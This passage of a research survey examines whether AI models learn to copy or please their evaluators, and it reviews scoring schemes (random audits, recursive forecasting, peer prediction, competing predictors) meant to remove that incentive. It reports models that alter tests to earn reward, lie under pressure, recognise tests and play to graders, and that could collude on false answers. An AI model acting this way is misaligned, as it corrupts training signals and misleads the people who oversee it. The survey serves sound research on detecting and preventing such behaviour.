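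The method also gave larger gaps for models that cheat. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that earned rewards on programming tasks by altering the tests that checked its code. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. Similar training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so these models had apparently learned something more general than how to alter them.

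### How far these results reach

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so their figures don't necessarily apply to models that OpenAI released. The checkpoints also come from a single training run. Training on synthetic documents could change more than the intended belief, or one party's documents could be more convincing than another's. A difference in how convincing the documents are could bias the gap at any one checkpoint, but it can't easily explain why the gap grows from one checkpoint to the next.

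The main limitation for the question of copying is that the documents described the grader's preferences, not its beliefs about the world. A model can choose quotation marks to please a grader without saying anything false. The broken promise comes closer because the late checkpoint deceived its supervisor, but it didn't adopt a mistaken belief of the grader's. The results make belief-copying more plausible by showing that a model's beliefs about its grader can strongly affect its honesty. To test for belief-copying directly, researchers would have to teach one copy that the grader believes a claim, the other that the grader believes the opposite, and both that users want the truth.

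A zero gap is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurements became reliable. Models that could recall a planted preference when asked didn't always recall it during a task. vigji's replication found no effect in Olmo 3, which could mean that the model wasn't reward-seeking or that the planted beliefs didn't affect its work.

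The test can also fail if the model recognises it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model concluded that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that choice. Its choice would count as serving users on the behavioural measure, even though its reasoning was reward-seeking. GPT-5.5 similarly treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the users' style. The researchers planted beliefs through training partly to make models less likely to recognise the test, and they are unsure whether this method will keep working on more capable models.

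### Can the model predict the verdicts?

A model can deliberately copy an evaluator only if it can predict the evaluator's judgments, so a developer can ask it to predict them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, after training a model to find profitable plans within simulated regulations. Another language model simulated what each plan would achieve and scored it. A high-scoring plan might have exploited a real loophole in the rules, or only a quirk of the simulator.

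The researchers collected 441 pairs of plans, with both plans in a pair written by the model in response to the same prompt. In each pair, one plan had earned a positive score and the other hadn't. They asked the model which plan the scoring system would rate higher, showing it each pair in both orders. The model was right in 53.7% of the 882 attempts, barely better than chance.

The order of the plans affected the model's choice more than which plan was successful. The model was right 66.0% of the time when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it chose the first plan 58.5% of the time even when that plan was unsuccessful. The 7.5-point difference between 66.0% and 58.5% is the only sign that it could tell the plans apart. If the researchers had always put the successful plan first, they would have greatly overestimated the model's ability.

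Liu and colleagues conclude that the discovered plans weren't simply the result of gaming the simulator's preferences. The test is good evidence against a deliberate strategy based on predicting verdicts. It is weaker evidence against gaming in general, because reinforcement learning can make answers more acceptable to a judge without teaching the model to predict the judge's verdicts. Reinforcement learning did make answers more acceptable in Zhou's experiments. A model that recognised the purpose of the question could also pretend not to know the answer.

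A model that knows the right answers can predict most of a good evaluator's verdicts without knowing anything about the evaluator, so testing whether it can foresee the evaluator's mistakes requires looking at the verdicts that are wrong. Even if the model predicts all of these correctly, that shows only that it is able to copy the evaluator. It may still not do so, just as a good teacher can often predict a pupil's wrong answer without giving that answer herself.

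### Asking again without the pressure

If a model answers differently under pressure than when asked neutrally, the neutral answer can be used to estimate what it would otherwise report. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty with this comparison. Each of its 1,500 examples has a factual proposition, a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact.

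The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes/no facts they add two indirect questions. For example, a model that says Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when asked for a route to the French capital. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that the model has no clear belief. Otherwise, they count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers. A mistaken model gives the same wrong answer throughout, so they don't count it as lying.

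Ten leading models of the time lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of the examples. Across a larger group, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. Those models are now old, but the problem remains. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

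A contradiction shows that the pressure changed the model's statement. MASK mostly applies pressure through the task it sets, so it doesn't measure how often models adopt a grader's beliefs. To adapt the method, a developer could ask the model about the road once in a prompt that identifies the evaluator and once in an ordinary conversation. Consistent answers wouldn't rule out copying. Training might have taught the model to give the evaluator's 0.3 whenever anyone asks about the road, or the model might mistake the ordinary conversation for another test and give the answer it expects to score well. Indirect questions could help. If the model reports a 0.3 chance of flooding but routes every delivery to avoid the road, it is probably using a higher figure.

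### Knowledge that training has suppressed

When training has changed a model's answers in every ordinary setting, researchers have to find a setting that brings the old answers back. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) approached this problem artificially, by training models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it, so that researchers would know what they were looking for.

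Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose developers had already trained them to hide facts. Chinese Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 questions on censored topics and compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts.

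Several simple methods brought out more of the facts. One was to have the model continue plain text instead of replying in its usual chat format. Another was to put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question. Training one model to be honest on unrelated subjects raised the share of facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. That training contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have had the information.

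Some of these methods probably work by disrupting the models' habit of concealing facts, since even unrelated ordinary conversations made the models more truthful. None of the methods removed all the false answers, so failing to elicit a fact doesn't show that a model lacks it. Similarly, Yue and Vance's students could still name former capitals when they weren't allowed to refuse.

When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model also judged the answer's truth almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and one of the two models confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. A developer who suspects copying may therefore do better to hide whose answer is under review than to ask the model whether it has been honest.

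### Reading knowledge from inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In principle, a developer could train one to distinguish true statements from false ones, then apply it while the model answers a disputed question. If the probe indicated a flood but the model answered "no", the model would appear to encode the correct answer while giving a different one.

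The evaluator's belief may also leave a trace in the model's internal activity, and a probe can pick that up instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for a method that looks for truth without using any labelled answers. The method gives the model a question with "yes" attached and the same question with "no" attached. It then looks for a probe whose outputs for the two versions, a and b, minimise

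[a − (1 − b)]² + min(a, b)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when one of them is 0, which favors a definite answer over an uncertain one. A perfect truth detector would give a = 1 and b = 0 for a true statement, for a total of zero. But a perfect detector of the evaluator's opinion, or of any other yes/no feature of the question, would also score zero.

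In one experiment, researchers added a character called Alice, whose opinion was chosen at random, to questions about whether film reviews were positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at classifying the reviews. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) improved average accuracy in a similar test by adjusting the model's internal activity before training the probe, which helps when a distracting opinion is prominent.

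Labelled answers help more. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In one addition task, for example, Bob's answers treated a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's, measuring performance only where the two would give different answers. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

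Labels don't remove the ambiguity completely. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is always what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to track either. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on the models' middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers were less predictable. The probes worked when a name in the prompt triggered the mistakes, but they might not work on a model that learned to repeat an evaluator's mistakes over a long training run.

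### What a probe adds to the answer

Even a probe that finds the truth may not have found anything hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and it answered "yes" to every one. Yet when given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe ranked the valid one higher 96% of the time.

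Most of the information missing from the model's yes-or-no answers was still present in its output scores. A language model gives every possible next word a score before choosing one. Without any probe, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the valid conclusion higher 89% of the time. The model still always answered "yes" because the score for "yes" was always well above the score for "no". Shifting the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model from the same family, the probe had almost no advantage over the output scores.

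A model like this would agree with every evaluator who believed "yes", which could easily look like copying. Villuri and colleagues suggest comparing the probe with the output scores to find the problem. If the scores rank the answers well, the problem is the model's cut-off. If the probe does well and the scores don't, the model has information that its answer doesn't use. If neither does well, neither has found any knowledge to recover. Only identifying the second case requires access to the model's internal activity, and even that finding wouldn't show that the model withheld the information to please an evaluator.

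Output scores can also show that a model changed its answer at the last moment. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined models that reason in writing before answering multiple-choice questions under pressure. When the reasoning stayed correct but the final answer was wrong, the correct letter was still the most probable one 84% of the time just after the reasoning ended. This suggests that the failure occurred between the reasoning and the answer, and makes it less likely that the pressure had persuaded the model.

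Probes can also fail. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a probe trained on true and false statements may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, not to whether the model treats it as true. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes could distinguish a deceptive model from an ordinary one, but they could not detect a model that rationalised its answers, because the rationalisations lacked the internal signs of conflict that the probes detect. If training taught a model to persuade itself of the evaluator's view of the road, a probe might find no conflict even though the gauge readings still indicated a flood.

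Finding the internal components behind agreement doesn't reveal its cause either. Shapira and colleagues identified a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users in open models, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The same weights apparently supported both copying-like behaviour and justified deference.

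Monitoring a model's internal activity can at least help detect when it recognises a test, because a model may notice this without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which is evidence that the representation had been affecting its behaviour.

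## Which ways of scoring remove the reward for copying?

Scoring every answer against the outcome removes the reward for copying, but many outcomes take a lot of work to establish, become known too late or never become clear. Four methods are meant to work with less information about outcomes: checking a random sample of answers, breaking a distant forecast into short steps, scoring answers by how well they predict other models' answers, and no longer using evaluators' reactions as a reward.

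### Checking a random share of the answers

Suppose the outcome settles a share a of the questions, the evaluator's ruling settles the rest, and the model can't tell which is which. The best report then follows from the two expected Brier penalties in the running example. Without the terms that the report can't change, their mixture is

a(p − r)² + (1 − a)(p − q)²

This is smallest at p = (1 − a)q + ar. With r = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the best report is 0.3 + 0.6a, so checking one question in five moves it only from 0.3 to 0.42. That is still far from the honest report of 0.9, but it depends on the gauges again, and anyone who knows a and q can work out from the report that r is 0.9.

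If the model must answer yes or no and r is 0.9, "yes" scores a point with probability 0.3 + 0.6a, so the honest answer is better once a, the share of questions settled by the outcome, exceeds 1/3. For a less confident model with r = 0.6, the threshold rises to 2/3. If the evaluator always rules "no" when its belief is 0.3, it never rewards a "yes", and the threshold for the model with r = 0.9 becomes 5/9.

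Developers can make up for rare checks by giving checked questions more weight. If each one counts w times, their effective share rises from a to aw/(aw + 1 − a). At a = 0.2, any weight above 2 makes the honest yes/no answer score higher, and a weight of 16 raises the best report to 0.78. If the outcome settles only 1% of questions, the weight must be about 50 for the honest yes/no answer to score higher.

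Developers could also ignore the evaluator's rulings and score only the checked questions. The best report is then exactly r, however small a is. But the score is noisy when few questions are checked. With 1,000 questions and a 1% check, it depends on only ten outcomes.

None of this works if the model can recognise the checked questions. It will then report 0.9 on those and 0.3 on the others, whatever the weights. Partial recognition is also a problem. Suppose half the questions are about this week and half about next year, and 38% of the first half and 2% of the second are scored against the outcome. The overall share is still 20%, but the best reports are now 0.53 for this week and 0.31 for next year. Real checks tend to be uneven in this way because some kinds of question are much easier to check than others.

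### Checks during training

Developers who want a guaranteed improvement need some information about which answers are correct, beyond the evaluator's verdicts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) considered a fixed automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They proved that the full record of questions, answers and verdicts looks the same whether or not any accepted answer is wrong. Developers therefore cannot detect the errors by analysing that record, and no adjustment based on it alone is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing right ones.

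They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits. After training on the checker's verdicts alone, the model had 99.4% of its answers to new prompts accepted, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used audits of a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct, nearly matching the 97.2% reached with a full audit. A quarter was probably enough because copying the hint was a single habit, so penalising the copies that the audits caught discouraged the rest too.

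Random audits failed to reduce cheating in a harder setting. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs, but the model could make an incorrect program pass by supplying its own test function. A program that passed received a reward of 3.5, a failed program that at least compiled received 0.5, and a cheat that an audit caught received −2.5. When audits covered a random third of the passing programs, 46–56% of the programs late in training were cheats, about the same as with no audits (53%).

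The rewards may explain why. A cheat had a 67% chance of earning 3.5 and a 33% chance of earning −2.5, for an average of about 1.5, three times what an honest failure earned.

One remedy is to make the penalty larger when audits are rarer, so that the average reward is the same as under a full audit. Li and colleagues tried this on a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, and cheating fell below 1%. But the occasional huge penalties made training noisy, and the models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models trained with a better-targeted audit.

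In the better-targeted audit, Li and colleagues started with the problems that had the fewest passes, where a successful cheat gets the biggest boost. This is because the training procedure compares 16 attempts at the same problem and boosts a pass much more if few of the others pass. On the procedure's scale, the boost is 3.75 for the only pass in the group and 0.56 for one of twelve. On the programming task, this approach nearly eliminated cheating within about ten training steps and needed about half as many audits as random selection. It worked with a budget of 20% of the passes but not with 10%.

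These models exploited weak tests rather than copying beliefs, but a model that copies a mistaken evaluator faces the same trade-off. Both studies also had a reliable way to establish the truth. Li and colleagues warn that if the stronger check has blind spots, training will push the model towards them.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Random checks are difficult when the truth takes months to emerge. In *Recursive forecasting* (Redwood Research, 2026), Arun imagines a model whose developers always rewarded it soon after it answered. They could score its short-range forecasts against outcomes, but had to score longer-range ones by a reward model's immediate judgement. The model learned to forecast the next few weeks accurately and to write impressive arguments about anything later.

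Arun proposes replacing a long-range forecast with a chain of short-range ones. The dates below are from the post's example of a November election, and the probabilities are invented.

1. On August 7, the developers ask the model to predict what it will say in September about what it will say in October about the election. It answers 0.60.
2. On September 7, they ask what it will say in October. It answers 0.70, so the August answer gets a penalty of (0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.01.
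3. On October 7, they ask for the probability that the candidate will win. It answers 0.80, and the September answer also gets a penalty of 0.01.
4. On November 7, the candidate wins, and the October answer gets a penalty of 0.04.

The argument for honesty starts at the election and works backwards. In October the model does best by reporting its true probability, because the election's outcome determines that score. In September it does best by reporting the average of what it might say in October. If it thinks new polls are equally likely to move it to 0.8 or 0.4, that average is 0.6, which is also its September probability of a win. The same reasoning applies in August. The model waits only a month for each reward, so even a model that cares about nothing beyond that month has a reason to forecast the election well.

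The chain depends on its last step, which settles the final score. Without it, the model could report 0.3 every month and never be penalized. If an evaluator who believes 0.3 rules on the result in November, the best October report is 0.3, even if the evaluator is mistaken. The September and August reports predict the October one, so 0.3 is the best report in those months too.

The developers must therefore still control the rewards when the outcome arrives, and they must measure that outcome correctly. Arun gives the example of asking a model which method of auditing AI systems will work best, then judging the methods on artificial test cases. The model would be rewarded for recommending a method that does well on those cases, even if that method would miss real problems.

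Small biases can also build up. Suppose a preference for optimistic answers adds 0.02 to each of a model's reports, and each report also takes into account the same bias in later ones. Over twelve monthly steps, the first forecast ends up 0.24 too high. Arun expects training to correct this, because each step's bias produces a visible error. That seems right in principle, but the training signal is weak. A bias of 0.02 adds only 0.0004 to the expected penalty at each step, whereas a direct forecast that was 0.24 too high would add about 0.058.

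A forecast can also make itself true. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask whether their competitors will stay cautious over the next six months. The model predicts that they won't, each company decides that being the only cautious one is too risky, and they all speed up. The forecast scores well, although a more hopeful forecast might also have come true.

The model must also believe that the developers will score it as promised. If it suspects that it is being tested and that no later reward will come, it may go back to writing whatever looks good immediately. The post includes no experiments. Its scoring rule closely resembles temporal-difference learning, an established method that trains each estimate to match the next one, but this doesn't show that a language model would respond to the promise.

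### Scoring answers by what they reveal about other answers

For some questions, nobody can ever establish the truth. Peer prediction can still score people or models on these questions by comparing their answers with one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts a version for language models in which a weak model, called the expert, compares the answers. Several participants answer the same question, and the procedure scores one of them, called the source.

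1. The expert gives a probability for another participant's answer without seeing the source's answer.
2. It then reads the source's answer and gives a new probability.
3. The source earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
4. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then adds up the scores.

The expert can earn a score of its own for accurate probabilities. It never has to decide who is right.

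In the road example, suppose several models can see upstream gauges and each answers "yes" or "no" to whether the road will flood. Honest models say "yes" 30% of the time. When one says "yes", another does so 80% of the time, and when one says "no", another says "yes" about 9% of the time. If the expert knows these frequencies, the source's scores are:

| Source's answer | Other model says "yes" | Other model says "no" |
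|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | ln(0.80/0.30) = 0.98 | ln(0.20/0.70) = −1.25 |
| "No" | ln(0.086/0.30) = −1.25 | ln(0.914/0.70) = 0.27 |

The source's gauges show high water, so it assigns a probability of 0.8 to another model answering "yes". Answering "yes" therefore scores 0.53 on average, and answering "no" scores -0.95. The expert gave "no" the higher probability, but copying that belief would lower the source's expected score, because the source is scored on how much it improves the expert's prediction.

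Qiu and colleagues build on a theorem about this kind of scoring. It assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities for every combination of honest answers. Everyone answering honestly is then an equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. In the example, honest models average 0.26 over all weeks, while a single model that always said "no" would average −0.19.

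Real models don't share a prior. A second theorem doesn't require them to, as long as there are many participants and experts whose priors come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, because a lie that would mislead one expert is unlikely to mislead the rest.

### Could the participants agree on something false?

The theorem allows profitable equilibria other than honesty. If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert learned the new code, they would all score the same 0.26.

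The participants might also all agree to copy the expert's belief. If they always answer "no" and the expert notices, it can already predict another participant's "no" with certainty, so the source's answer adds no information and earns zero. If the expert keeps its old probabilities, however, each "no" earns 0.27, slightly more than honesty does on average, and always answering "yes" would earn 0.98. The protection therefore depends on the expert adapting to how the participants answer. In the experiments, the expert could adapt to some extent because it read their answers to a few earlier questions.

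Even an adapting expert can reward agreement on something irrelevant. Suppose all the models answer "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters, which happens half the time. An expert that has learned that they always agree, but can't count letters reliably, would raise its probability for another model's answer from 0.5 to 1 after seeing the source's answer. The source would score ln 2, or about 0.69, on every question. The theorem excludes this case by allowing a report to depend only on the model's own honest answer.

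If the models learned the same misconception from the same texts, their sincere answers will help predict one another. The method will then reward those answers, even though the models didn't coordinate.

It can also fail to reward information that only one model has. If the other models have no access to any gauges, a "yes" based on high water doesn't help predict their answers. In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a large and diverse group, so that no model can be sure that it alone has a piece of information. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, but in both cases describe it as closer to a heuristic than to a robust solution.

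### What the experiments found

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary language-model judge recovered less, whether the judge had 0.135 billion or 7 billion parameters.

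The answers came from four copies of one model, only one of which was instructed to deceive. This setting favours the method because the false answers were in the minority. In separate tests with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher in an evenly split group, but results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The deceptive models had not agreed on a strategy, so these tests don't show how well the method would resist collusion.

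Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation for the surprising advantage of a small expert. A strong expert can often work out the answer itself, so the source's answer adds little. A weak expert depends on the source, so it predicts much better after an honest answer and much worse after a misleading one.

Judges showed the opposite pattern. They did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold difference in size. But when the task was to identify correct answers, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A judge with 7 billion parameters did better than either, with a correlation of 0.24. The correlation between a subject's average score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics, near zero in the humanities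 and negative in general knowledge.

### A predictor with no stake in the reaction

The methods so far all reward a model for its answers and try to choose a better reward. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead proposes training a system to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data, without ever rewarding it for how anyone responds to its estimates (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*).

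An ordinary language model trained on a road warden's note that a flood is unlikely learns to produce similar sentences. Under the proposal, software would first rewrite the note as "the warden wrote on Friday that a flood was unlikely", which is true whether or not the river floods. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter the training data as plain facts. Training would also have to include the truth of the warden's claim as a separate, unobserved variable.

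The predictor would then answer two separate questions, whether the road will flood and what the warden will say, and would earn nothing for pleasing the warden. With the earlier figures, the probability of a flood given the gauge readings is 0.9, but the probability that the warden will call a flood unlikely is only 0.26 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). Once the data show that the warden has called a flood unlikely, the probability of a flood falls to about 0.69, as in the earlier example of justified deference.

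The training penalty would be zero only when the predictor's probabilities match those that Bayes' rule gives for the fixed data and a chosen prior. Developers couldn't reward a version of the predictor for the effects of its answers, or use those effects to choose between saved versions. If an evaluator objected to the 0.9, later training data could include the objection only as a record that somebody had objected.

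This would remove the direct reward for copying, but the predictor could still learn to treat "the road floods" as meaning "people would say that the road floods", as the human simulator did with the diamond. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor should learn the true meaning because one fact about the world can explain many people's statements, measurements and later events. That is plausible where the data include direct observations, but if every source makes the same mistake and no measurement contradicts it, both meanings fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues list the claim among their assumptions and say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge.

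The rewriting step is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues set out what it must achieve but give no complete algorithm. Whatever decides which entries count as facts would itself be a kind of evaluator, and the predictor would have to treat that evaluator's errors as true. Even a perfect predictor could be wrong about the world, since it would match only what the data and the prior support.

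One safety theorem states that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose errors would allow serious harm, is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of the training penalty before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if we assume that such a C exists. The difficult part is showing that C × R is small, and neither number can be computed directly in practice.

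Bengio and colleagues suggest that R is tiny by imagining a harm that requires 10,000 separate misjudgements. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a predictor that had learned to answer like a trusting person could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. The paper reports no trained system, so we don't yet know whether the method works in practice.

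### What each method needs

| Method | Truth | Time | Other requirements | When copying could still pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Reliable answers for a sample | Until the checks are complete | Checks that the model can't foresee | The model recognises unchecked questions |
| Recursive forecasting | The final outcome | A short wait at each step, the full wait for the last | A model that trusts the promised scoring | An evaluator's opinion settles the last step |
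| Peer prediction | None | No wait | Peers with overlapping knowledge and independent errors | Peers share a mistake, or the expert doesn't adapt |
| Disinterested predictor | Some directly observed facts in the data | No wait for each answer | A new data format and training method | "True" comes to mean "what people say" |

Random checks are the obvious choice for the road, because anyone can look at it on Sunday. Recursive forecasting suits questions whose outcome will be clear but is far off. Peer prediction is the only one of the four methods that never needs the true answer. That makes it attractive for questions nobody can settle, but a shared mistake would also be hardest to notice on those questions.

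*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared random checks alone with several methods that combine them with peer prediction. Under fairly general conditions, the combined methods needed at least as much checking to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone as random checks alone needed to make it each participant's best strategy regardless of what others did. The analysis predates the version of peer prediction that Qiu and colleagues adapted, so it doesn't settle whether theirs would do better. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) offers a scale for such comparisons, on which 0 means that a method does no better than paying at random and 1 means that it does as well as checking every answer.

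## What changes when arguments can move the evaluator's belief?

If the model's report can change the evaluator's belief, the model can score well by changing that belief as well as by copying it. In the road example so far, the evaluator has believed 0.3 regardless of the report. Now its belief after receiving a report p is b(p). A report is a fixed point if p = b(p). The evaluator then ends up believing what the model reported, so no disagreement remains.

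Suppose the evaluator averages its own belief of 0.3 with the report p, so its new belief is b(p) = 0.15 + 0.5p. An honest report of 0.9 moves it to 0.6, still 0.3 below the report. The only fixed point, where the report equals the new belief, is 0.3, the evaluator's starting belief. An evaluator that fully trusts the report has b(p) = p, so every report is a fixed point and the evaluator's agreement is no evidence about the river.

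### Trust rewards exaggeration

Suppose again that the evaluator rules "yes" with a probability equal to its belief, and the model pays the Brier penalty against that ruling. The expected penalty is now

b(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − b(p))p²

With full trust, the penalty simplifies to p(1 − p). An honest report of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.09, but a report of 0 or 1 gets none. The model therefore gets a perfect score for saying that the road will certainly flood or certainly won't, whatever the gauge readings are.

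If the evaluator gives the report half the weight, the penalty simplifies to 0.15 + 0.2p. An honest report gets a penalty of 0.33, copying the evaluator's original 0.3 gets 0.21, and reporting 0 gets only 0.15, so the model does best by exaggerating the evaluator's original leaning. The effect weakens as the evaluator trusts the report less. The best report is 0.2 if the evaluator gives it a quarter of the weight, and 0.3 if the evaluator gives it none.

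### Predictions that influence their own outcomes

The same mathematics applies when a forecast changes the event it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in his 1956 paper that this does not happen.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. If the AI announces p, the probability of a run becomes

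f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points, so each would be accurate once announced, but none of them gets the best Brier score. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.09, and announcing 0.6 has one of 0.24. The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, which has an expected penalty of only 0.054. It is slightly inaccurate, because announcing it raises the probability of a run to 0.946 rather than 1, and it is very likely to ruin the bank.

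Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, even when there is only one fixed point. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no influence. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules whose best reports come as close as desired to fixed points if the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise constructs a simple class of yes-or-no rules that discourages manipulation.

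These repairs would help less in the road example. A fixed point is an accurate forecast when the outcome determines the score, but it is only agreement with the evaluator when the evaluator's ruling does. For the evaluator that splits the difference, the only fixed point is its original belief of 0.3.

Having several fixed points creates a different problem. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced, so an AI that picks one is choosing the startup's chance of success. Heitzig proposes that the AI instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule set in advance. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption, this set is the range from the probability if the AI gave no answer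 to the fixed point that repeated announcements would lead to. If the startup's chance would be 0.3 without an answer and repeated announcements would lower it to 0.1, the AI reports "0.1 to 0.3".

### Making two predictors compete

In the earlier hospital example, patients get extra care if their predicted risk of death is above 70%. Suppose the care would cut a patient's risk from 90% to 20%. The forecast with the best score is then exactly 70%, which is just low enough to withhold the care. Hudson's joint scoring rules score predictors against each other, which removes this reward for steering the outcome.

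The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the care and one without it. But it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. Deaths among untreated patients are easier to predict, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.09 compared with 0.16 for treated patients. The model therefore gets its best expected score by claiming that the care would make things worse, so that the hospital doesn't try it.

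Under a joint rule, two models each make both forecasts, and each model's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. For each option, the hospital believes the more hopeful forecast. If one model predicts that 95% of treated patients will die, the other can predict 20%, get the patients treated, and score 0.75² ≈ 0.56 points on average. Neither model gains from making the outcome more predictable, because this would help its rival just as much. Hudson proves that the decision maker then gets its preferred option in every equilibrium, and that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee that result.

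The proof assumes the models have the same information. Hudson also trained small networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained without competition became good at predicting the outcome of whichever action the decision maker took, because they steered it towards actions with predictable outcomes. Their forecasts for the other actions got worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network also removed manipulation the network had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

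In these experiments, the outcome of the chosen action settles the score. Suppose two models compete over the evaluator's ruling instead, and the evaluator splits the difference between its own 0.3 and the average of their reports. The first model's expected penalty minus the second's is then

0.5[(p₁ − 0.3)² − (p₂ − 0.3)²]

Each model now does best by reporting 0.3. Competition has removed the reward for exaggerating, but what remains is the original reward for copying.

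### Market making

A bare number gives the evaluator no way to tell a good forecast from a bad one, whereas gauge readings might. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training a model to predict what a person would believe after hearing the relevant arguments. It works with a second model that looks for those arguments. In the road example, training could go like this:

1. The predictor estimates the probability the person will end up giving to a flood. It says 0.3.
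2. The arguer writes whatever it expects to move the person furthest from that prediction. It presents the gauge readings.
3. The predictor reads the argument and revises its prediction to 0.85.
4. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing. Training rewards the predictor for having matched the person's final belief at every step, and the arguer for how far each argument moved the prediction.

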